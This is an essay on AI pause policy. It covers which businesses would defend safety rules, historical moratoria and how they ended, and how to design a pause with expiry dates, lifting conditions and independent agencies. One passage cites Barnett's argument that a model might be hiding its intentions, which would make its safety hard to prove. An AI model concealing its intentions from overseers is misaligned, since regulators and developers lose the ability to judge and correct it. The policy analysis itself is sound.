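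Some businesses would have reasons to defend AI safety rules, though. Auditors would lose customers if audits became voluntary, and insurers would lose premiums if developers no longer had to buy cover. A developer that had spent $4 billion on safeguards would be at a disadvantage if the government let a rival proceed without similar protections. Washington Monthly suggests that oil and gas companies with low methane emissions might similarly support strict limits that hurt their competitors.

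Auditors, insurers and developers with good safeguards would defend a safeguard gate, which lets developers proceed once their safeguards are adequate, more readily than a fixed pause. During a pause, there are no new models to audit or insure, and even developers with good safeguards have to wait. Companies with idle data centres also have more reason to lobby against the pause with each month it lasts. Even under a gate, auditors would want audits to be compulsory but not necessarily difficult. Auditors may also be too weak at first to protect a rule. The proposed delay in Europe unsettled AI-governance specialists, a young profession, but they didn't prevent it.

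*How long do policy changes matter*, a study mainly of American state referendums, finds no evidence that policies create their own support over time. The explanation that best fits its data is that policies last because people stop thinking about an issue after the vote. If so, a pause would be harder to sustain, because AI is unlikely to drop out of the news while other countries are still developing it.

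### When a temporary pause becomes permanent

Matthew Barnett worried in 2023 that AI restrictions would last too long. He put the chance at 10% to 50% that governments would impose restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years and had no fixed end. These could take the form of an openly permanent ban, a temporary ban that governments kept extending, or rules so strict that they amounted to a ban.

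Barnett compared moratoria that ended quickly with others that turned into lasting bans. Four of his examples show how differently a pause can end.

| Pause | Whom it bound | What others did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, informally | France tested its first bomb in 1960 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and a treaty banned all but underground tests in 1963 |
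| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Nobody by law. Leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms | Scientists abroad largely joined in | A conference in 1975 replaced it with precautions that matched each experiment's risk |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | Scientists with US government money for work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Privately funded and foreign laboratories could carry on | The government lifted it in 2017 and introduced a new review process |
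| German nuclear power, 2011 | The country's oldest reactors, for three months | Neighbours such as France kept theirs running | Germany decided to give up nuclear power and closed its last reactors in 2023 |

Barnett counts the nuclear test moratorium among those that became permanent, but it collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks. The lasting ban came from a treaty two years later. The virus research pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health then exempted ten of them. The issue remained unsettled, and Trump ordered another funding pause in May 2025.

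The two biology pauses ended because scientists wanted to get back to work and could agree on precautions. They already knew a good deal about containing microbes, for instance with sealed laboratories and weakened strains. Barnett doubted that AI developers could offer anything similar. If a model might be hiding its intentions, he argued, nobody could prove it safe within six months, and perhaps not for decades. The overhang from a long pause would also make lifting the pause more frightening. And people who wanted to protect jobs might want to keep it even if the safety problem were solved.

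David Manheim, who supported a moratorium in the same debate, didn't see lasting restrictions as a failure. He wanted governments to ban dangerous systems indefinitely and allow each type of AI once developers could show it was safe. He also thought governments needed to build a "stop button" early, because they couldn't build one after discovering they needed it.

Events since 2023 suggest that an AI pause is more likely to end early than to become permanent. Governments have revoked, narrowed or postponed AI rules, and the industry that wants to keep building has far more money than the biologists of 1974 did. But Germany's electricity companies also had billions at stake, and they lost the fight over nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. A comparable AI disaster could have a similar effect.

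### Designing a pause that lasts but can end

**Expiry dates** make a pause less likely to become permanent, but they also give developers a date to wait for. Patashnik advises giving a short life only to programmes that quickly win loyal supporters, who will then demand renewal. He would make programmes with scattered beneficiaries last at least ten years. By that reasoning, a short pause would probably lapse on schedule, because its beneficiaries are scattered. Legislators could limit the damage by deciding in advance what replaces it. If developers then had to have safeguards in place before releasing a model, one that had spent the pause only buying chips still couldn't release its model.

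Conditions for lifting a pause can be as binding as a date. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule may prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as policymakers write them down beforehand. The conditions also have to be hard to manipulate. The EU set fixed dates for its postponed duties instead of tying them to the publication of technical standards, which would have let anyone who could delay the standards delay the law. If a pause lasts "until AI is safe", its supporters could prolong it by disputing every test. The law would have to name the test, specify who runs it and set a deadline for the decision.

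**Independent agencies** can make a threat more believable. Many governments let independent central banks set interest rates because an elected government may be tempted to allow inflation before a vote. In the example with the $4 billion safeguards, an official whose only job was to enforce the rule would block the unprepared model despite the $20 billion cost. The developer would know this and prepare. But an official who ignores costs might keep a pause going for too long. Politicians can also undo a rule by underfunding the agency that enforces it. Fees from large developers will fund New York's new office, which should make that harder.

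Updating thresholds without new legislation keeps limits from becoming outdated. New York's law applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, but as training becomes more efficient, a growing number of capable models will fall below that threshold. The state's regulator can write new rules "as needed", a power that California's regulator lacks. However, an agency with this power can also loosen rules without much publicity. A law could let the agency tighten a threshold alone but require a vote to loosen one. That would help prevent gradual weakening, but it would increase the danger Barnett described. He partly blames the stagnation of American nuclear power on regulators who could keep adding restrictions.

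### Do pause campaigns make lasting rules harder to get?

In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argues that people who care about catastrophic risks should oppose campaigns for a pause. He wrote the essay after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. The idea drew support from the left of one party and the right of the other, and Leicht thinks such alliances rarely win over the moderates who decide whether a bill passes. He argues that moderates can instead condemn the pause to show that they aren't against technology, and that the dispute then spreads to more modest safety bills.

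Leicht thinks a successful campaign for a pause could do more harm than a failed one. Groups worried about jobs or energy have more political influence than those worried about catastrophe, so they would shape the details. Politicians facing an election would pass a domestic ban and leave the international treaty for later. Chips, money and researchers would then move abroad, as the displacement argument predicts. He would start with transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection, then build a market for independent audits, and then add narrower rules to fix problems the audits found. That order would create auditors and government offices with a stake in the rules before developers had to give up much.

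Leicht says pause advocates usually answer that radical demands make moderate ones look reasonable. He replies that this works only if moderates want a milder version of the same thing, and he saw none who did. Some have appeared since, including the employees who signed the July statement and Amodei, with his plan for pacing. This weakens Leicht's argument only slightly, because Amodei didn't credit the campaigners for his change of mind.

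Advocates can also point to New York, where legislators asked for much less than a pause and still lost their ban on releasing unsafe models. Leicht expects his plan to take months to years, and new laws typically stay vulnerable for about a decade. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years don't think they can wait that long. Leicht answers that nobody knows enough about where the technology is going to justify such a drastic step.
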